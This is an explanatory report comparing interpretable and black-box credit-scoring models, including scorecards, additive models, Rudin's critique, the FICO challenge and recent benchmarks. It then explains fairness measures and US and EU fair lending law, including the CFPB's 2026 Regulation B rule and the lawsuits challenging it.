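The lender can fix this by dropping or combining inputs, or by requiring each weight to have the expected sign. Until then, the scorecard is transparent because anyone can redo the sum, but it is not interpretable because the weights are misleading about what makes an applicant risky. The scorecard's length also makes it hard to interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) she recommends short models for most tabular data because people can handle only about seven items at once.

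### Short scorecards and rule lists

Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is the easy way to get a short scorecard, but it can lose accuracy. A method called RiskSLIM instead searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)) + λ × (number of factors used)

Here zᵢ is borrower i's total points, and yᵢ is 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. Each factor's points must be a whole number between −10 and 10. The first term measures how badly the points fit past loans, and λ is how much worse a fit the developer will accept to remove one factor.

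*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) tested RiskSLIM on census income data. It had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.891 for logistic regression and 0.894 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Most of the loss therefore came from restricting the scorecard to a few whole numbers, while leaving out interactions lowered the AUC by only about 0.003.

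A rule list is a series of if-then statements. One might read, "If the applicant has missed more than two payments this year, refuse; otherwise, if they use over 80% of their credit limits and their oldest account is under two years old, refuse; otherwise, approve." Algorithms such as CORELS search for the list that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

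When a lender uses a short list of rules, the rule that applied to a refused applicant is the reason for the refusal. But everyone who falls under the same rule gets the same estimate, so the list is a poor basis for setting interest rates.

### Curves instead of weights

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

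The curve for utilisation might stay flat up to 30% and then rise steeply, which a single weight cannot capture. The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research, learns these curves with small decision trees. Each tree may use only one factor, so adding up all the trees for utilisation gives its curve. The program can also add a limited number of terms for pairs of factors. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), individual predictions can be explained exactly because each is a sum of these terms.

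A lender can read a reason directly from such a curve. Suppose the curve for utilisation has a value of 1.4 at the applicant's utilisation of 90%, and the average value among people who were just approved is 0.4. Utilisation contributed 1.0 to the gap between the applicant and that group. The lender does the same for every factor and lists the largest contributions, much as the comments to Regulation B describe for scorecard points. If the model has no pair terms, these contributions are also the Shapley values, so the lender doesn't need to estimate them. The lender still has to choose the reference group and decide how to describe any pair terms, but it can see which pairs the model uses and report the two factors together.

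*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an additive model, built by Duke researchers, in which the curves for certain factors can only rise or only fall. One of these factors is an external summary risk estimate, on which higher values are safer. Everyone with an estimate starts at −1.094. The model then adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, 0.748 if below 71 and 0.782 if below 64. An applicant at 73 therefore gets 0.269, and one at 85 gets −1.094. Training cannot make any of these steps negative, so a better estimate can never add risk.

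### Boosted trees that can't penalise more income

Boosted trees can follow a similar restriction, called a monotonic constraint. When the training program considers splitting a tree on income, it discards any split that would give the higher-income branch a higher predicted risk. It also limits later splits so they cannot reverse this order. Predicted risk then falls or stays level as income rises in every tree, and therefore in the sum of the trees.

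The guarantee applies when the other inputs stay the same. If the model also uses the debt-to-income ratio, the lender must constrain that too, so that a lower ratio never raises the risk. Otherwise a pay rise could still hurt an applicant by lowering the ratio.

Constrained trees are easier to defend but still not fully interpretable. A lender knows that more income cannot count against anyone, but not how much it helps a particular applicant, because that depends on other factors. Constraints can also stop the model from learning real patterns. In the simulated credit records discussed earlier, a constraint on credit history would have hidden the fact that a short history was less risky for people with high utilisation.

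### Rudin's argument and the FICO challenge

Rudin argues that organisations should stop using post-hoc explanations to justify opaque models in high-stakes decisions. The argument has three premises:

1. When the data consist of meaningful factors, a carefully built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
2. A post-hoc explanation is not faithful to what the opaque model computed.
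3. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed or needlessly complicated model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.

If all three hold, an organisation should build the interpretable model. Rudin suggests banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A lender could also ask a vendor for this information.

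Rudin supports the accuracy premise with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well. Limited data usually cannot single out one best model, so this set is often large, and a large set probably contains an interpretable model. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. By this reasoning, small lenders should face a trade-off less often than large ones, because their data rule out fewer models.

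A 2018 competition became the standard example. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 factors from credit bureau data. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions. According to Rudin, FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

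IBM won first prize with a model made of two rules, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the rules were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. As part of the judging, data scientists saw the explanations and tried to predict the model's output, which favours models short enough to remember.

Rudin's team at Duke ignored the instruction to build a black box and submitted the additive model described above, which received a separate award. Chen and colleagues later compared it with other models on the same data:

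| Model | AUC on the original factors | AUC after dividing factors into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Duke's additive model | – | 0.806 |

Preparing the data improved logistic regression by three points, nearly three times the gain from switching to XGBoost on the original factors. With the prepared data, the choice between the two models hardly mattered. The comparison may be slightly unfair to XGBoost. Boosted trees can find their own ranges, so their large gain from using Duke's ranges suggests that the first XGBoost model was poorly tuned.

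Chen and colleagues also tested the method behind IBM's rules and found an accuracy of 71% but an AUC of only 0.621. That looks too low, because half the borrowers here defaulted, and a yes-or-no rule with 71% accuracy should then have an AUC of about 0.71. Even 0.71 would be nearly 0.10 below the additive model's AUC. The rules were good at sorting applicants into two groups, but a lender that sets prices by risk also needs to rank the people within each group.

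FICO announced that the winners had shown that complex machine-learning algorithms can also be explainable, while Rudin concluded that complexity had gained nothing. The results fit Rudin's conclusion better, because a model with six conditions won first prize.

### What the critics answer

The FICO results may not generalise far, because the dataset contained ready-made factors such as the number of months since the last delinquency. Duke's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind. The Rashomon argument shows only that a good interpretable model probably exists. Rudin admits that such a model may be hard to find and that many organisations lack analysts trained to build one. This is less of a problem for additive models now that free software can fit explainable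 boosting machines.

Rudin argues that every explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. This argument applies to a simple model that imitates a complex one, but it applies less well to Shapley values, which divide up one prediction and aren't meant to reproduce the whole model. A list of four reasons is incomplete even when it comes from a scorecard, and US law allows that. The more serious problem with Shapley values, discussed earlier, is that lenders have no agreed way to divide the joint effect of interacting factors among them.

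*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin by rebuilding a predictor from a model's explanations and measuring how much accuracy remains. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP values 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the data 0.900. The paper concludes that a lender could keep the accurate black box and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. These results are good evidence that SHAP values carry real information on average. But a rejected applicant is entitled to the true reasons for one decision, and a high average AUC cannot establish that the reasons drawn from SHAP values are true in that case.

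Critics also question whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked people to predict the output of models for student performance and house prices, and to name the most important factor. Participants did at least as well with black boxes as with interpretable models. When shown a decision tree, they often picked the factor at the top even if another mattered more.

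The finding weakens the case for interpretable models as an aid to loan officers, who have to anticipate and question a score. It matters less for adverse action notices, which need correct reasons even if the lender's staff could not have guessed them.

An interpretable model can also give redundant reasons. For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk, Duke's model listed four main factors, two of which were an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less. A lender would have to merge these two before sending a notice, as it would with near-duplicate factors from boosted trees.

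Much of this dispute depends on whether an interpretable model predicts as well as a more complex one. If it does, a lender has little reason to accept even a small risk of giving false reasons. If it predicts worse, the lender will approve more people who default or refuse more who would have repaid, and some applicants will be worse off too.

### How large the gap is in credit data

Older studies mostly favour complex models. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that methods combining many models gained a consistent three to five AUC points. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites work by Alonso and Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, in which XGBoost and random forests (averages of many decision trees) consistently beat the other models.

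The best recent comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The methods included a new kind of model, the tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. A lender gives the network data on its past loans, their outcomes and the new applicants, and the network predicts the applicants' risk without further training.

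The table shows the average AUC for logistic regression, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost, and TabPFN-3, the most accurate foundation model:

| Data | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets, full size | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Nine large datasets, cut to 750 loans each | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Six large datasets, 15% defaults | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
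| The same six, 0.25% defaults | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

On the full datasets, logistic regression was 3.5 points behind CatBoost and about five behind TabPFN-3. The choice of software mattered almost as much as the choice between simple and complex models, since XGBoost averaged only 0.725. With only 14 varied datasets, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression, but TabPFN-3 differed significantly from both.

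These gaps probably overstate how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model, because Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model. Plain logistic regression misses both curved relationships and interactions, and an additive model can capture the curves and stay readable. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets from many fields. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, just above two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM led by 0.14 points.

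Additive models may also have an advantage when borrowers change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that an additive model with interactions ranked in the top third on a large general benchmark. They also found that additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training data, as happens when a lender trains a model on loans from a boom and uses it to assess applicants in a recession. But these tests were not specific to credit. The most useful missing evidence would be a direct comparison between a well-built explainable boosting machine and TabPFN-3 on many loan datasets.

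### When the gap grows and when it vanishes

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) treats interpretability as a limit on which models the training program may choose. The limit can exclude the most accurate model, but when there are few loans to learn from, it can also keep the program from fitting chance patterns in the data. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

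The results of Baesens and colleagues fit this account. With 750 loans, CatBoost's lead over logistic regression nearly disappeared, and when defaults became very rare, it did worse than logistic regression. At a default rate of 0.25%, the smallest of the six datasets would have had about 59 defaults, close to the 43 delinquencies at the credit union with 5,100 loans.

Foundation models did best where boosted trees lost their advantage. At 750 loans, TabPFN-3 was still 2.7 points ahead of logistic regression. A small lender could therefore still face a trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabPFN-3 is especially hard to read because each prediction depends on the lender's whole table of past loans.

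But the evidence for small portfolios has weaknesses. The 750-loan samples came from large datasets, which may differ from a small lender's loan book. Among the datasets that were already small, two of TabPFN-3's largest gains over CatBoost were on HMEQ (5,960 loans) and Thomas (1,225). *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), the AI vendor zypl.ai's benchmark of 19 public default datasets, excluded both after an audit.

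The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Credit bureaus already summarize years of payments in factors such as the number of missed payments, so a curve for each factor captures much of the useful information. An additive model lost no accuracy on the FICO dataset, which has about 10,000 loans and only bureau data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models fall behind when the outcome depends mostly on interactions among many factors.

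Raw bank transactions come without such factors, so they fall outside Rudin's accuracy premise. Revolut, a UK-based financial technology company, built neural networks that read the transactions directly. *PRAGMA* (2026) reports large gains in credit scoring when the model grew from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. No small lender could collect the training data, which consisted of 24 billion events from 26 million users (*CADENCE*, 2026).

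A small lender can calculate factors such as monthly overdrafts from its applicants' transactions and put them in an additive model. *PRAGMA* measured the gains of larger networks over smaller ones, so its results do not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using an additive model instead.

### What an AUC point is worth

A rough calculation shows how these differences affect the number of defaults. Assume that 10,000 people apply for car loans, 8% of them would default, and the lender approves the 80% with the best scores. Assume also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. Of the 8,000 approved borrowers, 396 default with an AUC of 0.75 and 383 with an AUC of 0.76.

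In the earlier example, a repaid car loan earned $900 and a default cost $8,100, so replacing a defaulter with a repayer is worth $9,000. The extra AUC point is therefore worth about $117,000. The lender could instead keep defaults at 396 and approve about 104 more people, all of whom repay. The 3.5-point gap between logistic regression and CatBoost would be worth about $378,000.

A credit union with 500 applications a year would gain one twentieth as much, about $6,000 for one point and $19,000 for 3.5 points. The gain also depends on how much the lender loses on each default. If the lender recovered most of the money and lost only $1,000 per default, one point would be worth about $25,000 to the large lender and little more than $1,000 to the credit union.

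A one-point gain in AUC can also leave every lending decision unchanged. This happens if a new model is better only at ranking people whose risk is between 1% and 3%, and the lender approves all of them at the same interest rate. Conversely, the black boxes tested by Bell and colleagues did no better than interpretable models on general measures of accuracy, but did better at picking the top 25% of cases. A lender should therefore compare models near its own cut-off.

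Errors in the predicted default rate can cost a lender more than it gains from ranking borrowers better. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. With the same error in the car-loan example, a lender that set prices directly from the predictions would undercharge by about $115 per loan, while the extra AUC point is worth only about $15. The lender can correct the predictions afterwards, but it needs enough loans with known outcomes to do so reliably.

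Small lenders also have trouble measuring the gap on their own loans. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.75 calculated from 43 defaulters and about 5,000 repayers has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Testing two models on the same loans narrows the margin for the difference between them, because both tend to make the same mistakes, but it would probably still be several points. A credit union of this size could not tell from its own records whether a complex model was one point better or one point worse than a simple one.

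## What fairness in lending means, and what the law forbids

A lender that understands how its model scores applicants must still check that the scoring is lawful. Suppose a scorecard for student loans subtracts points for attending certain colleges. If most students at those colleges are Black, the lender may be breaking discrimination law, even though anyone can see the deduction and repayment records from past loans may support it.

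ECOA bans lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and those who have exercised certain consumer rights. For almost 50 years, Regulation B applied the ban to neutral practices with unequal effects as well as to intentional discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since July 21, limits the ban to intentional discrimination. Other federal and state laws still cover neutral practices with unequal effects for some loans.

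### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender commits it by charging women more than men with otherwise identical files, or by using a model that takes sex as an input. This is disparate treatment even if the lender isn't hostile to women and sincerely believes that the difference reflects risk.

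Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not the lender intended to discriminate.

A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. Many factors in a US credit file are proxies to some degree, because income, wealth and credit history differ by race on average. Calling a factor a proxy therefore doesn't settle whether a lender may use it.

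Suppose a bank offers overdraft lines only to people who earn at least $40,000, and this excludes 45% of the women who apply and 30% of the men. The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, so there is no disparate treatment. Whether there is disparate impact depends on the justification. Until 2026 the official comments to Regulation B used an income requirement as their example, and suggested that it would probably be lawful if the lender could show a link between the requirement and creditworthiness for that amount of credit. If people who earn $30,000 repay small overdrafts just as reliably, the bank would struggle to show that link.

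The college example is harder. The model does not use race, so there is disparate treatment only if somebody chose or kept the factor to disadvantage a racial group. An applicant's college might predict repayment because its graduates earn less, or because it reflects their families' wealth. The lender can check by adding each applicant's own income, degree and debts to the model. If the college no longer predicts repayment, the lender could have used those facts directly, and it will struggle to justify marking people down for their classmates' record. If the college still predicts repayment, the lender has a better defence. The Massachusetts attorney general's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest involved a factor of this kind.

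Suppose a lender finds that its model underestimates Black applicants' creditworthiness because their credit records are shorter, and adds race as an input to correct the error. Adding race may well improve the predictions, but it is still disparate treatment because two applicants who differ only in race would get different scores, and the lender's good purpose is not a defence.

ECOA has a few exceptions. A statistically sound scoring system may consider age, though Regulation B does not let it count old age against an applicant. Lenders may also run special purpose credit programmes for groups that would otherwise have trouble getting credit. The 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

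A lender can also use data on race to test a model without giving the data to the model. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this remains lawful. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but nothing in the disparate impact part of the rule forbids these tests.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a credit score sorts applicants into two bands. In the high band 95% of people repay, and in the low band 60% do. The lender approves only the high band. Two groups of 1,000 people apply:

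| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band (all approved) | 800 | 500 |
| Low band (all refused) | 200 | 500 |
| Would repay a loan | 880 | 775 |
| Would repay and get approved | 760 | 475 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 86% | 61% |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 50/80, or 0.625. Lenders often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This "four-fifths" guideline comes from 1978 federal guidance on hiring and is not a legal limit in lending.

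Equal opportunity, in the technical sense, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. This lender fails the test because it approves 86% of such people in one group and 61% in the other. In practice it could only estimate these figures, because it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Calibration requires that a given score mean the same risk in both groups. The score passes because, in each group, 95% of borrowers in the high band and 60% in the low band repay.

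The lender treats everyone in the same band identically, and the score is equally well calibrated for both groups, but the lender rejects 39% of the creditworthy people in group B and only 14% of those in group A. Most people in the low band are creditworthy, and half of group B is in that band.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender could close the gap between 86% and 61% by also approving 324 people from group B's low band. About 194 of them would repay, which would raise the approval rate among group B applicants who would repay to 86%. But group B's overall approval rate would then be 82%, slightly above group A's, and 19% of its approved borrowers would default, compared with 5% in group A.

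In the earlier car-loan example, the lender earns $900 on a repaid loan and loses $8,100 on a default. At those figures, each loan in the low band loses $2,700 on average, so the 324 loans would lose about $875,000, more than the $585,000 the lender earns on the whole high band. The lender would also be refusing people in group A who have the same score as people it approves in group B, which is disparate treatment if the groups are racial.

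Approving the same share of group A's low band would avoid the disparate treatment, but it would raise group A's approval rate to 95% and reopen the gap.

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. For any group, let r be the share of applicants who would repay, a the share of approved borrowers who repay, t the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. Counting people gives

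a / (1 − a) = [r / (1 − r)] × (t / f)

In group A, 88% of applicants would repay. The lender approves 86% of them and 33% of those who would default. In group B, 77.5% would repay, and the lender approves 61% of them and 11% of those who would default. In both groups, about 95% of approved applicants repay. If the lender approved the same share of repayers in both groups, and the same share of defaulters, the repayment rate among approved applicants would have to differ, because the groups' overall repayment rates differ. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups repay at the same overall rate or the lender approves nobody who would default.

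The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. A year earlier, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar theorem for scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the average score of repayers or of defaulters must differ between the groups, unless the groups repay at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly.

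Calibration and equal opportunity are compatible, although people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that they aren't. After the lender approves the extra 324 people, its two bands are still calibrated, and creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. In exchange, the lender gives up a single cut-off for everyone and equal treatment of the people who would default. Under US law, using different cut-offs is risky for the lender when the groups are defined by race or sex.

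The theorem also takes the repayment rates as given. Group B may repay less often because past discrimination left its members with smaller savings, or because lenders charged them more. Calibration alone does not show that a model is fair. Suppose half of the people in the low band have a 92% chance of repaying and the other half have a 28% chance. The average is 60%, so a score that gives them all 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a lender using it would refuse many people whom it would approve with a better score.

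### The three-step test for disparate impact

The legal test comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, whatever the company intended, because the requirements had no demonstrated connection to doing the job well. Regulation B applied the idea to credit from 1977. A case usually runs in three steps:

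1. The challenger identifies a specific practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group. In the two-band example, the practice is refusing the low band, and the approval rates of 80% and 50% are the evidence.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Since a loan in the low band loses $2,700 on average, this lender has a strong answer.
3. The challenger shows that the lender could meet the need about as well in a less harmful way, which is called a less discriminatory alternative.

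Suppose bank transaction data would let the lender separate the 92% half of the low band from the 28% half, in both groups. It could then approve 100 more people in group A and 250 more in group B. Approval rates would rise to 90% and 75%, and the adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.625 to 0.83. The new loans would earn an average of $180 each, or $63,000 in total, before the cost of the data. A lender that knew this and kept the old score would probably lose at the third step.

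When an alternative is this good, a lender can easily obey the law. Usually, though, the fairer model is a little less accurate or costs more to run, and there is no fixed rule for how much accuracy or money a lender must give up. Finding fairer models is a separate technical task.

### The April 2026 rule

In April 2025, an executive order required federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed to remove it from Regulation B that November and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The bureau now says the statute never included it.

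The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, mainly because the act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. These words describe a result, whatever the motive. Federal employment laws likewise refer to actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA makes it unlawful only to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic, and the bureau finds no language about results in it.

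Opponents answer with another part of the 2015 ruling. The Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans also bans discrimination without mentioning results, and the Court held that it too covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that this section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law had covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, all concern the open use of a protected characteristic, such as asking about marital status.

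The opponents' best evidence is a Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments, which stated that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, says 50 years of consistent authority supports this side. The bureau considers the report too weak to override the text of the law. It adds that only two federal appeals courts have ruled that ECOA covers effects, that neither analysed the wording closely, and that the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that it does without deciding the question.

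Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answers that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A simpler reply is that ECOA also requires adverse action notices, which a lender can fail to send by accident.

The bureau has the better argument on the text alone, although the history supports its opponents. The current Supreme Court usually gives priority to the text. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the question will reach the Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

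About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most of them opposed it. Their complaints included having only 30 days to respond, over the Thanksgiving holiday. The bureau replied that "policy cannot override the law" and that the number of detailed comments proved there had been enough time. An agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments, but a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to deal with serious objections. A credit union association, by contrast, welcomed the flexibility. One anonymous commenter predicted that banks would hardly change their fair lending programmes, because state officials and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims.

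The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate, so a lender no longer violates it merely by giving people a negative impression. A lender still may not put up a sign offering credit only to people under 65.

### Two lawsuits against the rule

On May 27, 2026, two fair lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in Washington, DC, over its final rule on Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the consultancies as BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders find and reduce disparities and stand to lose business under the rule. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the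 bureau's authority, and that the appointment of the bureau's acting director was invalid.

They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027, and the loser will probably appeal.

The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed another suit in Massachusetts on October 29, challenging all three parts of the rule. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund, described the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

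Rejected applicants can still bring their own disparate impact claims under ECOA and argue that the bureau has misread the statute. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts need not defer to an agency's reading of a federal law. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. So for now, a disparate impact claim under ECOA against a lender that relied on the new rule is unlikely to succeed.

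### What federal law still forbids

Disparate treatment remains illegal for every kind of credit. Under the new comments to Regulation B, it includes using a neutral factor as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. A lender would violate ECOA if it added the college factor to exclude Black applicants, but not if its training program picked the factor out of 300 others, unless someone kept it for that purpose.

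Statistics can still be evidence of intent. If a lender refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants with similar files, a court may infer that race played a part. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to say that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the bureau left this to the courts.

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling stands. The act applies to loans for buying, building or improving a home and to loans secured on a home, which can include business loans. A community bank that makes mortgages and car loans therefore has to justify unequal effects under federal law only for the mortgages.

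The ruling also set limits that help lenders. The challenger has to show that a particular policy caused a statistical disparity, not just that the disparity exists, and the law targets only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

Federal agencies have become less likely to enforce this part of the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed disparate impact from its bank examinations in July 2025, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the new rule as part of a series of steps to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement. Mia Bonta, a California legislator, accuses the administration of "gutting" the fair housing staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development and of dropping cases about redlining, in which lenders avoid neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. Her account is partisan, since the Greenlining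 Institute, an advocacy group, published it in support of her own bill. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

### State law

For car loans, credit cards and other credit that has nothing to do with housing, liability for effects now depends mostly on the state.

Illinois has gone furthest with its Civil Rights Safeguard Act, which was signed on July 31, 2026, and covers loans and credit cards from January 1, 2027. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), a practice with a discriminatory effect is unlawful if it isn't necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest, or if another practice could serve that interest. A Springfield credit union's car loans will therefore be subject to an effects test that federal regulators have just abandoned.

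The Massachusetts attorney general took the position in a 2024 advisory that the state's anti-discrimination law covers algorithms that have the purpose or effect of disadvantaging a protected group. The office applied a similar view to lending in the Earnest settlement. But a settlement binds only the parties, so lenders don't yet know how much of this view a Massachusetts court would accept.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's complaints. The rule covers home lending, and state officials have named credit history and minimum income requirements as practices it covers. According to the suit, a challenger may rely on census figures instead of data on the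 lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap between groups is large. The lender also has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas under the usual federal test the challenger has to find one.

The association claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. It argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

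Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act in 2026, as McNamara reported in *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026) gives September 30 as the date of enactment. The June version of the bill would have required state officials to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least every four years for compliance with discrimination laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026).

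An examination programme of this kind adds inspections without changing what counts as discrimination. California's housing law already covers discriminatory effects in home loans, but the state's general civil rights statute, the Unruh Act, mostly requires intent. A small California lender may therefore have to show examiners that its mortgage model has no unjustified discriminatory effects, but meet a weaker standard for its car loans.

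### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination and does not require intent. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an "appropriate and necessary" way to achieve that aim. The directive applies to services available to the public, including loans. A 2004 directive sets the same standard for sex discrimination.

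"Necessary" sets a strict standard. Once a rejected applicant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none, or that the practice was justified. In the two-band example, a European lender would have to explain why it could not use the bank transaction data itself. This is closer to the New Jersey rule than to the usual American test.

EU law protects other characteristics less consistently. Its rules on indirect discrimination because of age, religion, disability or sexual orientation mainly cover employment, although many countries' national laws extend them to services. The new Consumer Credit Directive partly fills the gap by forbidding discrimination on a long list of grounds, including all of these, against consumers legally resident in the EU. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. It is not yet clear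 how courts will apply these rules to a credit score that nobody designed to discriminate.

Lenders in the EU rarely record an applicant's ethnic origin, so an applicant who suspects indirect discrimination may have no figures to begin a case with.

### Liability for effects when a model has no intent

A court can learn why a loan officer refused someone by reading the officer's emails and looking at how the officer treated similar applicants. A model trained on past loans has no motives, and a factor it uses may be useful partly because it indicates race, without anyone at the lender knowing. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, the lender can keep an unjustified penalty for attending certain colleges, however many people it harms.

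An intent standard also gives the lender a reason not to look for disparities, since a lender that finds one and keeps using the model has created possible evidence against itself. The applicant might lose even with that evidence. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not just that they knew of the harm and acted anyway.

The effects test avoids the problem of proving motive. It depends on how large the disparity is, whether the factor predicts repayment, and whether a similar model would do less harm. Experts can answer these questions from the model and the data, often more precisely than a court could answer them about a human decision.

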